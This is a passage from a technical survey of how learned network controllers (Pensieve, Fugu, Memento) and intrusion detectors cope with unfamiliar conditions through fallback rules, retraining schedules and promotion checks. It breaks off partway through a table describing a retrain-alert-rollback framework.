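The novelty trigger switches to the simple rule only after three alarms in a row, because single false alarms are too common. The test video has 240 segments and lasts about 16 minutes. If the detector wrongly flags 5% of samples in familiar conditions, it will raise 12 false alarms per video on average, and a player that switched at the first one would abandon Pensieve in practically every session. The chance of three false alarms in a row at any given point is 0.05³, or 0.0125%, so the player would switch by mistake in about 3% of videos.

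This calculation wrongly assumes that the alarms are independent. Two neighboring samples share 13 of their 14 readings, so whatever made the first look odd is usually still present in the second. If one false alarm follows another with a probability of 80%, the chance of three in a row is 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 3.2%, which is 256 times the figure for independent alarms. A single absurd reading stays in the window for 14 segments and could easily cause three alarms. Requiring three alarms helps when samples hover around the boundary, but the player still has to remove outliers before they reach the trigger.

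Waiting is also risky, because Pensieve chooses at least two more segments after the first correct alarm, and one wrong choice was enough to cause the 7.2-second stall above.

Rotman and colleagues treat the threshold as the operator's choice between performance and risk. A low threshold switches off the learned controller when it is most useful, while a high one keeps it running when it is failing. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) measures this tradeoff on a standard pendulum control task. A poorly trained controller never reached the goal alone. Combined with a fallback under the strictest setting, it always reached the goal, but the fallback took 99.5% of the actions. A looser setting cut the fallback's share to 55.5%, and the success rate fell to 72%.

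With a better learned controller, which reached the goal in 77% of runs on its own, the combination reached it in every run under both settings, although the fallback still took 88.3% and 73.5% of the actions. The combination also scored higher, at about −215 and −220, than the learned controller alone (−341) or the fallback alone (−373). A learned controller can therefore contribute even when the fallback is used often.

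### Results in familiar and unfamiliar networks

The experiments used six sets of throughput data. Two came from real mobile networks, 3G in Norway and 4G in Belgium. Rotman and colleagues generated the other four by drawing each value at random from a fixed probability distribution. They trained Pensieve on each set and tested it on all six, which gives six pairs where the training and test sets match and 30 where they differ. They tuned the two disagreement triggers until each scored the same as the novelty trigger in familiar conditions, so any difference in unfamiliar conditions comes from the signal rather than from how cautiously each trigger was set.

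Pensieve beat the buffer rule in all six matched pairs. Adding a trigger lowered Pensieve's score in these pairs, but it still scored above the buffer rule. Rotman and colleagues regard this loss as necessary for safety.

Pensieve usually did worse than the buffer rule when it was trained on one dataset and tested on another. The copies trained on the Belgian data and on one of the artificial sets did worse than the rule in nine of their ten tests on other data. In some tests, Pensieve did worse than a player that picked every bitrate at random.

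All three triggers improved Pensieve's average, median and worst result over the 30 mismatched pairs, but by very different amounts. Novelty detection had the best average and the best worst case. Value disagreement had the highest single result, probably because it sometimes kept Pensieve in use on unfamiliar data that Pensieve could handle. Policy disagreement had a slightly better median than the others, but its worst case was much lower and its average was below that of random choice.

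Rotman and colleagues suspect that training several copies of a policy network can produce different policies that are all good. The copies then disagree even in familiar conditions, and calibration has to raise the threshold so far that the trigger misses real problems. Value networks avoid this because they all assess the same policy.

The ranking of the triggers is based largely on artificial data. Only two of the 30 mismatched pairs, Norway to Belgium and Belgium to Norway, use data from real networks on both sides. The artificial sets also differ clearly in mean and standard deviation, the two quantities that the novelty trigger uses, so the test suited that trigger. A real network can change while its mean and standard deviation stay almost the same.

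The paper gives no rule for handing control back to Pensieve. If the switch is final, a false alarm in the second minute leaves the viewer with the worse controller for the remaining 14. The novelty trigger could also be used to decide when to switch back, since throughput readings keep arriving whichever controller is running. But a player that switched every time the trigger's result changed might alternate between the two controllers and vary the bitrate needlessly. *ReForge* (He and Liu, 2026) limits this alternation in a system that chooses among five controllers. A new controller takes over only if its score is higher by a set margin and the current one has already chosen a minimum number of segments. This condition applies to every switch, so returning to an earlier controller needs no separate rule.

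### Which simple rule to fall back on

He and Liu also ran a newer and broader test of Pensieve against simple rules. They trained Pensieve on five sets of recordings, which they group as 3G, and then ran it in simulation on four others. In the table, BBA is the buffer-based rule, and BOLA is the other buffer rule, described earlier. RobustMPC forecasts throughput cautiously and plans several segments ahead. FDASH applies hand-written fuzzy logic, in which a condition such as "the buffer is low" can be partly true.

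| Controller | Five familiar sets | New 4G | New 5G | New Wi-Fi | New 3G (Norway) | Average of all nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pensieve | 1.58 | 2.29 | 1.18 | 1.77 | −0.47 | 1.41 |
| BBA | 1.12 | 2.26 | 3.67 | 1.33 | −0.42 | 1.38 |
| BOLA | −0.48 | 2.54 | 3.69 | 1.82 | −0.87 | 0.53 |
| RobustMPC | 1.37 | 2.77 | 3.81 | 2.16 | −0.59 | 1.66 |
| FDASH | 1.34 | −3.82 | 4.03 | −13.48 | −4.98 | −1.28 |

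Pensieve again wins on familiar data, but its results on unfamiliar data are more mixed than in 2020. It loses badly to BBA on 5G, roughly ties on 4G and the Norwegian data, and wins on Wi-Fi. An alarm would have correctly flagged the Wi-Fi network as new, but switching to BBA in response would have made the video worse.

The choice of fallback matters at least as much as the trigger. Suppose a perfect trigger kept Pensieve in control on the five familiar sets and switched to BBA from the first segment on the four new ones. Based on the table, it would average 1.64, slightly below the 1.66 that RobustMPC reaches alone, with no learned model or trigger. With RobustMPC as the fallback, the perfect trigger would average 1.78. FDASH would have been a very poor fallback, even though it is a hand-written rule, does respectably on the familiar sets and is the best on 5G. An operator who tested it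 only on those six sets would not have discovered the problem.

Some tasks have no adequate simple rule. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* (Samaddar, Potteiger and Koutsoukos, 2024) uses human experts as the fallback for a learned agent that defends a computer network against intruders. A monitor checks the agent's action and the network's next state, and raises an alarm if that transition had a probability below a set threshold in the training data. A video player could not use this fallback because it chooses a segment every few seconds, which leaves no time to consult an expert.

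### Predicting harm instead of novelty

A general objection to novelty triggers is that an unfamiliar input need not lead to failure. The Wi-Fi result illustrates this objection, and Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) make it directly in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*. They trained a small neural network to balance a pole on a moving cart, then changed gravity and the pole's length and mass. Changes of mass hardly mattered. In many settings the pole stayed safely upright even though the movements became very unlike those in training, so a novelty trigger would have replaced a working controller.

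Lin and colleagues instead predict the system's path over the next few moments and raise an alarm if the path breaks a stated safety limit. Because the predictor can also go wrong on new data, they add a margin around its predictions, based on how accurate it has been recently. If the target is to miss 10% of the time, each miss widens the margin nine times as much as each success narrows it, so the long-run miss rate settles at 10% however the data change. This guarantees only the average, so many of the misses could still come together just after conditions change. The method also assumes that the system's state is known without error, which would not be true if a sensor were faulty.

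Xie and colleagues predict stalls in video streamed over Starlink, the satellite internet service, where throughput can collapse when a terminal switches satellites. Before the player requests a segment, an auditor makes a cautiously low estimate of the coming throughput and checks whether the segment would arrive before the buffer runs out. If it would not, the auditor lowers the bitrate. The learned controller still handles every other request, so the system never hands over control and needs no rule for handing it back.

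SafeSABR combines this auditor with training that penalizes the worst sessions. Together, the auditor and training cut the share of sessions with more than 10 seconds of stalling from 22.8% to 7.2% compared with advanced existing methods, while quality of experience fell by 1.8%.

*SafeLink-Agent* (2026) adds auditors to already trained controllers without retraining them. On difficult Starlink recordings, a learned controller called SABR with a fixed auditor had severe stalls in 12.33% of sessions. An auditor that became stricter when the buffer was low reduced this to 11.01%, but it intervened more often (12.48% of the time instead of 11.26%) and lowered the quality score by just under 1%. For Pensieve, auditing reduced severe stalls and raised the quality score, because avoiding long stalls improved the score more than the lower bitrate reduced it.

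Hè and colleagues look for harmful situations in advance. Their tool searches for bandwidth patterns that maximize regret, the difference between the controller's score and the best score among a set of reference methods under the same conditions. Unlike a plain novelty detector, regret distinguishes avoidable mistakes from networks so bad that every method fails. The tool then compares the choices step by step and produces short rules, such as one that lowers the bitrate when the buffer is unusually low and recent downloads are unusually slow. When no rule applies, the player uses Pensieve's choice.

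In the first round, the rules removed 85% of the gap that the search had found for Pensieve. After three rounds, the average gap that a new search could find fell from 4.84 to 1.24 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 1.09 in normal conditions. Performance on normal recordings improved slightly. The rules cover only the kinds of failure that the search found, within bandwidth limits that the operator chose. Outside those limits, Pensieve may fail without any rule applying, whereas a novelty trigger might still react.

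A model can also be built to estimate its own uncertainty. Gohil, Dev and colleagues, in *The Importance of Generalizability in Machine Learning for Systems*, studied models that predict how much memory bandwidth a mix of programs will use on Google's servers. The best model had an average error of 6.6% on four familiar server types and 56% on a fifth that was absent from training. They then built a neural network whose internal numbers vary randomly between runs. They ran it 100 times on each input and used the spread of the answers to measure uncertainty. The spread was 1.2 on familiar servers and 15.6 on the new type, so a scheduler with a threshold between those values would fall back to a heuristic on the new type.

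They also trained the network on only two of the server types. On two others, which were new to it but carried similar workloads, its errors were only 12.8% and 11.8%, with spreads of 1.9 and 3.4. Triggering the fallback for every new server type would have discarded useful predictions. However, the server type with the larger error had the smaller spread, so the spread can detect a gross mismatch but does not reliably rank modest errors. Each batch of 512 predictions takes 600 milliseconds on a powerful graphics processor, which is too slow for the fastest scheduling decisions. The experiments measured prediction error and did not run a scheduler with the fallback.

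A controller can use uncertainty without switching to a simple rule. In *Mobile Network Control with a World Model* (2026), a controller that puts radio cells to sleep to save energy plans for a range of possible futures. It lets the cells sleep less than it would with a single forecast, and violates its performance limit less often. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026), which deals with power grids, does switch to a fallback, and sets the uncertainty threshold for doing so on data kept out of training.

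### Models that generalize better

A controller that works well on more networks needs its fallback less often, but good results on familiar data are a poor guide to which controllers will work well on unfamiliar networks. *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* (2024) describes more than 100 training runs of Aurora, a learned congestion controller that sets how fast a sender transmits. Of 16 versions that all did well in training conditions, only seven also did well in unfamiliar ones. An offline selection procedure removed the other nine before use, which no trigger in service could have done with as few resources.

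Developers can also change how they train the controller. *SABR* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) attributes poor generalization to training sets that are too narrow, and trains its controller to imitate good decisions before refining it with reinforcement learning. SABR is the controller that still had severe stalls in more than a tenth of difficult Starlink sessions with an auditor in place. Two of its developers later helped build SafeSABR, which includes an auditor.

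On unfamiliar recordings, the larger model in *NetRL* beat BOLA and scored about 30% higher than NetLLM, an earlier controller built on a language model. But the larger model needs 7.9 gigabytes of memory, or 2.8 gigabytes in a compressed form that loses 5–8% of the quality.

Progress in congestion control has been uneven. *Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control* (Mazilu, Giacomoni and Parisis, 2025) systematically compared learned controllers with two widely used hand-written methods. It found that every existing learned controller underperformed when bandwidth and delay changed, though all withstood packet loss not caused by congestion. However, Hè and colleagues searched for the worst case, which a general comparison can easily miss, and found a pattern of occasional loss in which one learned controller, Sage, achieved 94% less throughput than a hand-written method.

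Retraining on the difficult cases changes the whole neural network, including the parts that worked. When Hè and colleagues retrained Pensieve on such cases, its gap in normal conditions grew by up to 24.3%. Sage's gap grew up to fifteenfold.

He and Liu avoid this by leaving their five controllers unchanged and revising only the short rules that choose among them. When a new network appears, a large language model reads measurements from 16 recorded sessions and rewrites the rules. The new rules take effect only if a simulation shows an average gain of at least 0.01 over all networks served so far, with no network more than 0.01 below its best previous score. After four new networks, the average score over all nine had risen from 1.43 to 1.79, with no drop in the scores for the familiar ones.

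For comparison, He and Liu had a small neural network make the same choice among controllers and retrained it for each new network. On the familiar sets, it ended at 1.44 without the acceptance test and 1.55 with it. The test can protect only networks from which someone has already collected recordings, so in the first sessions on a new network, the player still runs on rules that nobody has checked there.

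## Video streaming on a public service: what daily retraining achieves

A streaming service can collect recordings from its own viewers every day and retrain its model on them, so the training data always come from the network the model serves. Researchers tested this idea for years on Stanford University's *Puffer*, a free research website that streams live American television.

### What Fugu predicts

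*Learning in situ* (Yan, Ayers and colleagues, 2020) describes the site and its own algorithm, Fugu. Pensieve, the learned controller from the previous section, chooses the video quality itself, whereas Fugu's learned model only predicts how long a segment of a given size would take to reach the viewer. A hand-written planner then chooses the quality. The server receives the true arrival time seconds later, so it can check every prediction.

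The model is a small neural network. Its inputs are the sizes and download times of the past eight segments, the size of the proposed segment, and statistics that TCP keeps about the connection, such as the smoothed round-trip time. It outputs a probability for each of 21 ranges of arrival time, from under a quarter of a second to over 9.75 seconds. The planner plans five segments ahead, about ten seconds of video. It uses the same kind of score as Rotman and colleagues, which is quality minus the change in quality from the previous segment minus a penalty for stalling, here 100 points per second. But it measures quality by SSIM rather than bitrate. SSIM expresses in decibels (dB) how closely the compressed picture resembles the original.

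Suppose the buffer holds two seconds of video and the previous segment had a quality of 17 dB. The next segment comes in a 17 dB version and a smaller 14 dB version. The larger one has a 95% chance of arriving in one second and a 5% chance of taking four, which would freeze the picture for two seconds and lose 200 points. The expected penalty is 10 points, so the larger version scores 17 − 10 = 7. If the smaller one is certain to arrive in time, it loses only 3 points for the drop in quality and scores 14 − 3 = 11, so the planner picks it. A planner that used only the most likely arrival time would pick the larger one. When Yan and colleagues ran a version of Fugu that planned this way, the share of time stalled was five times as high.

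The researchers retrained the model every day on the past 14 days of data from all of Puffer's viewers, whichever algorithm served them, and gave recent days more weight. Each training run started from the previous day's model and took about six hours on a server with 48 processor cores. They chose a two-week window to keep the model current while avoiding catastrophic forgetting, in which a model trained on new data loses what it learned from older data.

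### The trial against the buffer rule

Puffer randomly assigns each visit to one of several algorithms, so every algorithm gets a similar mix of connections, programs and times of day. Viewers do not know which algorithm they have. The main trial ran for about eight months in 2019 and covered 637,189 streams to 54,612 internet addresses, totaling 13.1 years of viewing.

| Algorithm | Time stalled | Picture quality | Change in quality between segments |
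|---|---|---|---|
| Fugu | 0.13% | 16.64 dB | 0.74 dB |
| BBA (buffer rule) | 0.19% | 16.56 dB | 1.11 dB |
| Pensieve | 0.17% | 16.26 dB | 1.05 dB |
| RobustMPC | 0.12% | 16.01 dB | 0.98 dB |
| MPC | 0.22% | 16.61 dB | 0.79 dB |

Only Fugu beat the buffer rule on both stalling and picture quality. MPC uses the same planner as Fugu but forecasts throughput with the harmonic mean of the last five readings, so most of the difference between their results comes from the learned predictor.

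The buffer rule froze the picture for an average of 2.1 seconds more per hour than Fugu (6.8 seconds versus 4.7), a small difference in absolute terms. But the stalls were concentrated on connections slower than 6 Mbit/s, which accounted for 14% of viewing time and 83% of the stalls.

The source of the training data strongly affected performance. Yan and colleagues also trained a version of Fugu in an emulator, which replays recorded throughput over an artificial connection, and it did far worse with real viewers than every other algorithm. They then retrained Pensieve on recordings from Puffer itself, which improved it, but it still did significantly worse than the buffer rule.

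### Fresh versions against old ones

Yan and colleagues tested what daily retraining contributed to Fugu and found that the version retrained each day did no better than versions kept from February, March, April and May 2019. They assigned viewers at random to one of these versions. The comparison covered 490,596 streams and 10.7 years of viewing, and ended in January 2020, when the oldest version was about 11 months out of date.

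They suggest this may be because Puffer's audience changed little, or because newer data adds nothing once a model has seen enough. They also warn that a viewer on an unfamiliar network could still make the model fail before the next retraining.

*On Sample Selection for Continual Learning* (Dietmüller, Jacob and Vanbever, 2024) compares the daily version with the February version over almost 900 days. On average, the daily version's picture quality was 0.17% higher and it spent 4.17% less time stalled, a reduction of roughly a third of a second per hour of viewing. Retraining it took six hours on a large server every day. The results varied widely by month, with the daily version stalling half as much as the February version in some months and twice as much in others.

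### How much viewing a comparison takes

These comparisons take a long time because stalls are rare. Only 4% of the streams in the main trial had one, and the 13.1 years of viewing included 7.9 days of stalled video, divided among five algorithms. A few very bad sessions can therefore noticeably change an algorithm's result.

Yan and colleagues had at least 2.5 years of viewing for each algorithm. Even so, the 95% confidence interval for the share of time stalled (a range calculated to contain the true value in 95% of such trials) extended 13% to 21% above and below the estimate. With one year of viewing per algorithm, they could not have distinguished a 20% improvement from chance. Earlier papers had claimed gains of 3% to 25%, some from tests that lasted hours or days.

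They calculate that about two years of viewing data is enough to reliably distinguish two algorithms whose true performance differs by 15%. This looks optimistic for stalling, given their own confidence intervals, because the difference between two estimates is less certain than either estimate. In slides from a later talk, Yan puts the requirement at two years of data per algorithm for a precision of 20%.

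At the time, Puffer streamed about 60 days of video each day. If the whole site were used to compare two versions, collecting two years of viewing for each would take 24 days. Daily retraining would replace the version under test 24 times in that period. The trial could therefore test the effect of daily retraining averaged over months, but not the effect of any particular day's version.

Uncertainty shrinks roughly with the square root of the amount of data. If one day's version served a fifth of the viewers, its confidence interval would extend more than 100% on either side of the estimate. A version that doubled the stalling could therefore run all day without the data showing a problem. Chance could also account for some of the monthly swings between the daily and the February version, though probably not all.

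In a draft of their paper, Yan, Ayers and colleagues (2019) reported that viewers with Fugu stayed on the site 10–20% longer than the others. They then gathered more data and corrected bugs in their analysis tools. In the final paper, the increase was 5–9%, and it came entirely from sessions of more than three hours.

Random variation is much less of a problem on a larger service. Yan and colleagues understood YouTube to have more than 60 million streams running at any moment, which adds up to almost two years of viewing every second. However, they also cite a Facebook trial of 30 million streams in which a controller like Pensieve produced no detectable change in stalling.

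### Choosing what to retrain on

Dietmüller and colleagues attribute the disappointing effect of daily retraining to the training data. Fugu was trained on a million samples drawn at random from the past two weeks. Each sample contains the telemetry for a few recent segments and how long the next one took to transmit. Most sessions go smoothly, so most samples showed the same easy situations, and difficult ones were included only by chance. Doubling the number of samples to two million changed almost nothing, because the proportion of difficult situations stayed about the same.

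Their system, Memento, also keeps a million samples but prefers rare ones. Each day it adds the new samples to the stored ones and groups them into batches of 256 with similar outcomes and predictions. It then measures how far apart the batches are, using a symmetrical relative of the KL divergence. A batch with many close neighbors has a high density. Memento discards batches until the rest fit, with these odds:

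chance of discarding a batch ∝ exp(density / T)

At the default setting, T = 0.01, Memento is e² (about 7.4) times as likely to discard a batch with a density of 0.03 as one with a density of 0.01. At T = 0.1 the ratio is only 1.2, so the choice is nearly random. At T = 0, Memento always discards the densest batch. It recalculates the densities after each removal, so a crowded region thins out and then stops losing batches.

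A simulation of data-center traffic shows the effect on the stored samples. Dietmüller and colleagues gave each method room for 20,000 samples and mixed three kinds of traffic, two of them very rare. These are the samples left at the end:

| Method | Common traffic | Rare traffic (1.3%) | Rarer traffic (0.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memento | 9,053 | 5,696 | 5,219 |
| Random selection | 19,634 | 252 | 114 |
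| Newest samples only | 20,000 | 0 | 0 |

A noisy measurement also looks rare, so Memento relies on repetition to tell noise from a real pattern. It occasionally discards even rare batches. If each had a 1% chance of being discarded per day, half would be gone after 69 days. When a real pattern returns, such as congestion on one provider's network, new samples replace the lost ones. Random noise seldom returns in the same form, so it gradually disappears from the memory.

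Memento uses the same densities to estimate what share of the stored data lies in regions that the last training set did not cover, and retrains when that share reaches 10%.

### What Memento did for viewers

Memento ran on Puffer for 292 days from October 2022, during which viewers watched 10.8 years of video. It retrained four times in the first eight days and three times in the following nine months. Viewers spent 0.20% of their time with a stalled picture, compared with 0.24% for the February 2019 version, which Dietmüller and colleagues report as a 14% reduction. Average picture quality was 17.12 dB, compared with 17.14 dB. The worst 1% of predictions improved. The typical prediction became slightly worse because each rare sample in a full memory takes the place of a common one.

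The claim that Memento helps 3.5 times as much as daily retraining is less secure. Puffer discontinued the daily version 17 days into the trial, so the claim compares a 14% gain from one period with a 4% gain from another. If the intervals from the 2019 trial shrink in line with the larger amount of data, the margin of error on the difference is still about 9–14%, so a 14% gain is close to the smallest the trial could detect. Replays of three separate six-month periods give firmer support, since Memento beat random selection on the worst predictions in all three, although a replay cannot measure stalls.

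A second variant ran with T = 0, which meant it did not deliberately discard noise. It retrained 14 times and reduced stalls about as much, but picture quality fell to 16.39 dB. In an earlier deployment, where a software fault had disabled part of the distance measurement, this variant's picture quality eventually fell by more than 30%. The planner had at first compensated for the worsening predictions, so a trigger based only on picture quality would have reacted late. A trigger that compared predicted with actual arrival times could have reacted while the picture was still good.

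Other ways of choosing which samples to keep had trouble with noise or ordinary traffic. Keeping the samples that the model predicted worst gave at most about half of Memento's improvement, and with slightly different settings the model forgot normal traffic. Keeping the samples on which several models disagreed worked better than Memento at first, but later gave less than a third of its improvement. Dietmüller and colleagues suspect that this method collected noise, which made the models disagree about everything.

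### Rare readings and faulty ones

Memento keeps unusual readings that an outlier filter would remove. A filter that rejects readings differing from the usual throughput by more than a factor of five would remove many samples from collapsing connections, which are the ones that cause stalls. *Memory Population in Continual Learning via Outlier Elimination* (2023), however, removes outliers from the stored samples. It also cites studies in which random selection did nearly as well as more complex methods. On Puffer, random selection did well for the typical prediction, and its weakness appeared only in the worst predictions.

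Memento has the opposite weakness. It would favor keeping the false reading of 5,000 Mbit/s from a cached segment. Because cached segments keep occurring, such readings would look like a real but rare pattern. Dietmüller and colleagues therefore want only validated data to reach the selection step. Validation has to check how the value was measured, for instance whether any bytes crossed the network, and must not reject values merely because they are unusual. A player can also ignore an odd reading for its next decision and still save it for training.

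### Retraining schedules and forgetting

Recent work on other networks also supports retraining less often. *ADORN* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to decide when to retrain traffic predictors in Open RAN, a design for mobile networks with interchangeable parts. It settled at one to three retrainings per episode, compared with eight for a policy that always retrained. It also trains eight separate models for different traffic states to avoid forgetting, so that learning one state does not overwrite another. The reported errors for these models were measured during training, which is weaker evidence than a trial in service.

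*Data-driven mitigation of catastrophic forgetting in dynamic physical layer attack detection* (2026) deals with optical-network attacks that disappear and later return. When a detector's accuracy falls below a threshold, the method rebalances old and new examples in the training data. On laboratory data, this worked about as well as a deeper neural network.

In more general experiments, *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) found that updating a model too often or too rarely made forgetting worse. Frequent updates each reflect whatever the latest data happen to contain, while rare updates each change the model a lot at once.

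Regol and colleagues show that, over *T* periods, the lowest-cost schedule retrains at most *T* − √(α/*L*) times. α is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction in a period wrong, and *L* is the most that the error rate can differ between versions trained one period apart. Over 30 days, the limit falls below one if α is more than 841 (29²) times *L*, so a service should not retrain at all. The limit depends on a good estimate of *L*, and one sudden change in the network can make *L* large.

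Old models do sometimes fail badly. *How to Train Your Filter* (2026) tested learned filters, compact data structures that estimate whether an item belongs to a set. As the data shifted, filters that were never retrained sometimes gave around 1,000 times as many false positives as AdaptiveQF, a filter that adjusts after errors. Periodic retraining helped on only some datasets.

### Retraining or falling back

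A player can switch to the buffer rule before the next segment, whereas Fugu can learn about a new kind of network only after viewers have used it, and then needs six hours of training. On Puffer, switching to the rule would have added about two seconds of stalling per hour for an average viewer, so a false alarm would have done little harm. An older version of Fugu would have been an even better fallback, because the 2019 versions kept performing well, but only while the network stayed similar.

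A fallback does not help the model learn, so if the network has changed permanently, viewers stay on the second-best controller until someone retrains the model. Retraining brings back the risk of a bad version. On a site of Puffer's size, a day of viewing data would be too little to detect that a new version had doubled the stalling, so an operator there would have to catch the problem before release.

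## Intrusion detection: checking a retrained model before it goes live

An intrusion detector watches a network's traffic and flags connections that look like attacks. Companies add services and attackers change their methods, so a learned detector goes out of date and operators retrain it. Checking the new version is harder than it was for video. Puffer's server recorded within seconds how long a video segment took to arrive, but comparing two versions would still have taken weeks of viewing. Operators of a detector find out whether a connection was an attack only when an analyst investigates and labels it, which may happen days later or never. Attack labels are also scarce. If one connection in a hundred is an attack, an analyst who picks connections at random must inspect about a hundred to find one.

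### Seven days to inspect, one day to retrain

Suppose an operator retrains every day and a full inspection takes seven days. Inspectors approve Monday's version the next Monday, by which time the operator has trained seven newer ones. Keeping the gap at seven requires running seven inspections at once. If a single team inspects one version at a time, the live model can fall as many as 13 versions behind. The team approves version 0 on day 7, starts on version 7, and approves that on day 14, so the network is still running version 0 on day 13. If analysts also take three days to label traffic, the newest examples in a version's training data are already ten days old when it goes live.

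Retraining less often leaves fewer new models to check and may sacrifice little accuracy. Katalay, Dimandja and Masakuna (2025), in *A Multi-Criteria Automated MLOps Pipeline for Cost-Effective Cloud-Based Classifier Retraining*, combined several measures of distribution shift into one score and retrained only when it passed a threshold. On benchmark data that included network attacks, this took 1.4 retrainings on average, compared with three on a fixed schedule. Accuracy was 0.75 with either approach, but retraining by threshold cost a third less. Without any retraining, accuracy was 0.69.

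An operator who still retrains faster than anyone can inspect has three options. One is to keep the old version in service until the check is done. How much this costs depends on the network. Fugu's 11-month-old version did as well as a fresh one, but attacks can change overnight. Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion*, replayed recorded traffic in its original order. A detector trained on Thursday's traffic had a balanced accuracy of 49% on Friday's, no better than tossing a coin. (Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares, the attacks that the detector flags and the harmless connections that it leaves alone.)

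Another option is to automate the check and run it at every update. The operator can also limit what any version may do, as Tsai's guard did for servers. For example, the model might raise alerts while a fixed rule decides what to block, or the model might be allowed to block only a set number of connections per hour. The operator needs to inspect the limit only once because it applies to every future version, but it doesn't help catch attacks that a bad version misses.

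### Why yesterday's approval does not cover today's model

A test or proof applies to one set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Suppose a simple detector multiplies a computer's connection attempts per second by 0.1, adds its number of failed logins, and raises an alarm at 10 or more. An engineer can prove that every computer making at least 100 attempts per second sets off the alarm, because 0.1 × 100 is 10 and the number of failed logins cannot be negative. Retraining then lowers the weight from 0.1 to 0.08. A computer that makes 100 attempts per second with no failed logins now scores 8 and does not set off the alarm. The new version may well make fewer mistakes overall, but the old proof no longer applies to it.

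Tests have the same limitation. If one version of the model classifies 990 of 1,000 test connections correctly, the next may get the same score but make ten different mistakes, all on the attack that matters most.

Engineers can reuse the checking procedure, but its guarantee may cover only one version at a time. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues describe a statistical check that, under its assumptions, has at most a 10% chance of wrongly finding a new model better than the old one on the kind of traffic tested. If an operator runs 30 independent checks on models that are no better than the ones they would replace, each with the full 10% chance of error, the chance that at least one model passes is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. The operator can instead divide a total risk of 10% among the 30 checks, but each check then has to be much stricter and needs more labeled traffic.

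### Comparing two models fairly

A new model that may replace the serving model is called a challenger, and making the replacement is called promotion. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues argue that an alarm about changed traffic is a reason to train a challenger but not to promote it. Across the 250 alarms they examined, replacing the serving model helped more when its accuracy just before the alarm had been lower, with a correlation of about −0.7 between accuracy and benefit. The strength of the alarm had almost no relation to the benefit.

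The main experiments used three public collections of labeled traffic, CICIDS2017, UNSW-NB15 and ToN-IoT. Each stream came from one collection and had 100 windows of 128 connections, with a different kind of traffic gradually mixed in over the first 80 windows. Every experiment was repeated with 30 random seeds. In the original set-up, promoting a challenger after every confirmed alarm could reduce accuracy. On ToN-IoT, it lowered balanced accuracy by 4.95 points compared with never updating.

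Much of that damage came from how the researchers built the challengers. Before a measurement reaches the classifier, a preprocessing step rescales it by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. The original set-up calculated these two numbers once, from the first model's training data, and used them for every later model. Suppose connections used to average 100 packets with a standard deviation of 20, and now average 300 with a standard deviation of 50. Under the old scaling, the new values have an average of 10 instead of 0 and a standard deviation of 2.5 instead of 1. The classifier compares connections by distance, so the packet count can now outweigh other measurements. When each challenger had its own scaling, promotion on the same ToN-IoT streams raised balanced accuracy by 1.03 points.

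The challengers were also at a disadvantage because they trained on 512 connections of each class (harmless and attack), while the original model had trained on 2,000. To isolate this effect, the researchers ran streams in which the traffic did not change and proposed replacements at random times. They then compared the two training sizes on changing traffic. All the figures are in points of balanced accuracy.

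| Dataset | Unchanged traffic, 512 per class, against never updating | Unchanged traffic, 2,000 per class, against never updating | Changing traffic, gain from using 2,000 instead of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CICIDS2017 | −1.70 | +0.19 | +0.53 |
| UNSW-NB15 | −0.65 | −0.02 | +1.67 |
| ToN-IoT | −0.24 | −0.01 | +0.38 |

With equal amounts of data, the average harm on unchanged traffic almost disappeared. On changing traffic, the larger challengers gained mainly by raising fewer false alarms. On UNSW-NB15, the share of harmless connections flagged fell from 31.2% to 27.5%, which the researchers acknowledge is still far too high for a detector in service.

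This matters for daily retraining because a model trained on one day's labels can easily have less training data than the model it replaces. An operator could then blame retraining itself for damage caused by too little data.

### What a check on 32 connections can do

In these experiments, a challenger had to pass a small test, called the promotion gate, before going live. The challenger and the live model each classified 16 attacks and 16 harmless connections from recent traffic, and the challenger was promoted if its balanced accuracy was at least as high as the live model's. A strict version also rejected ties. With so few connections, a single mistake changed balanced accuracy by 3.1 points, so the gate could not reliably detect the half-point differences in the table, though it could catch a challenger that performed much worse.

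The gate helped when the challengers had too little training data. On the unchanged CICIDS2017 streams, the strict gate cut promotions from 3.7 to 0.23 per stream and the loss from 1.70 to 0.03 points. It did this mostly by refusing updates, which is the right policy when nothing has changed. Once challengers had 2,000 connections per class, neither gate had a measurable average benefit, and on changing UNSW-NB15 traffic the strict gate made results 0.34 points worse. An operator can therefore avoid most of the loss on unchanged traffic either by adding 2,976 training labels per challenger or by using 32 labels for a gate, though the gate cannot improve the challenger.

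The gates looked less useful in replays of traffic in its original order. In all 13 replays that Fernández-Barrios and colleagues ran, promoting every challenger did at least as well on average as keeping the first model. The table shows four of the replays, with gains in points over the unchanged model. The last column is for a formal gate that limits the risk of a false approval over the model's whole time in service.

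| Replay | Unchanged model's balanced accuracy | Promote every challenger | Strict gate | Formal gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CICIDS2017, Wednesday to Friday | 51.8% | +35.29 | +28.81 | +0.91 |
| CICIDS2017, Thursday to Friday | 49.0% | +36.07 | +26.51 | +1.56 |
| CICIDS2017, within Wednesday | 84.7% | +6.47 | +5.77 | +0.56 |
| UNSW-NB15, trained on the first 20% | 82.9% | +8.35 | +11.13 | +10.76 |

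When the old detector had collapsed, almost any challenger was an improvement, so checking challengers cautiously reduced the recovery. From Thursday to Friday, the strict gate lost about a quarter of the recovery and the formal gate lost nearly all of it. On UNSW-NB15, where the old model was still fairly good, both gates improved results. The researchers suggest checking carefully when the challenger's quality is in doubt, and avoiding delay when the serving model has clearly failed and the challenger is backed by comparable data. They did not test a system that makes this choice automatically.

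### Retrain, alert or roll back

Promoting or rejecting a challenger is not the whole decision, since an operator can also wait for more labels or undo an update. Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, built a framework, RAR, that includes these choices. It is always in one of five states:

| State | Model that answers | What ends the state |
|---|---|---|
| Serving | Current model | All three retraining conditions hold |
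| First release stage | New model for 20% of inputs, old model for the rest | 300 labeled results from the new model's share, or a failure |
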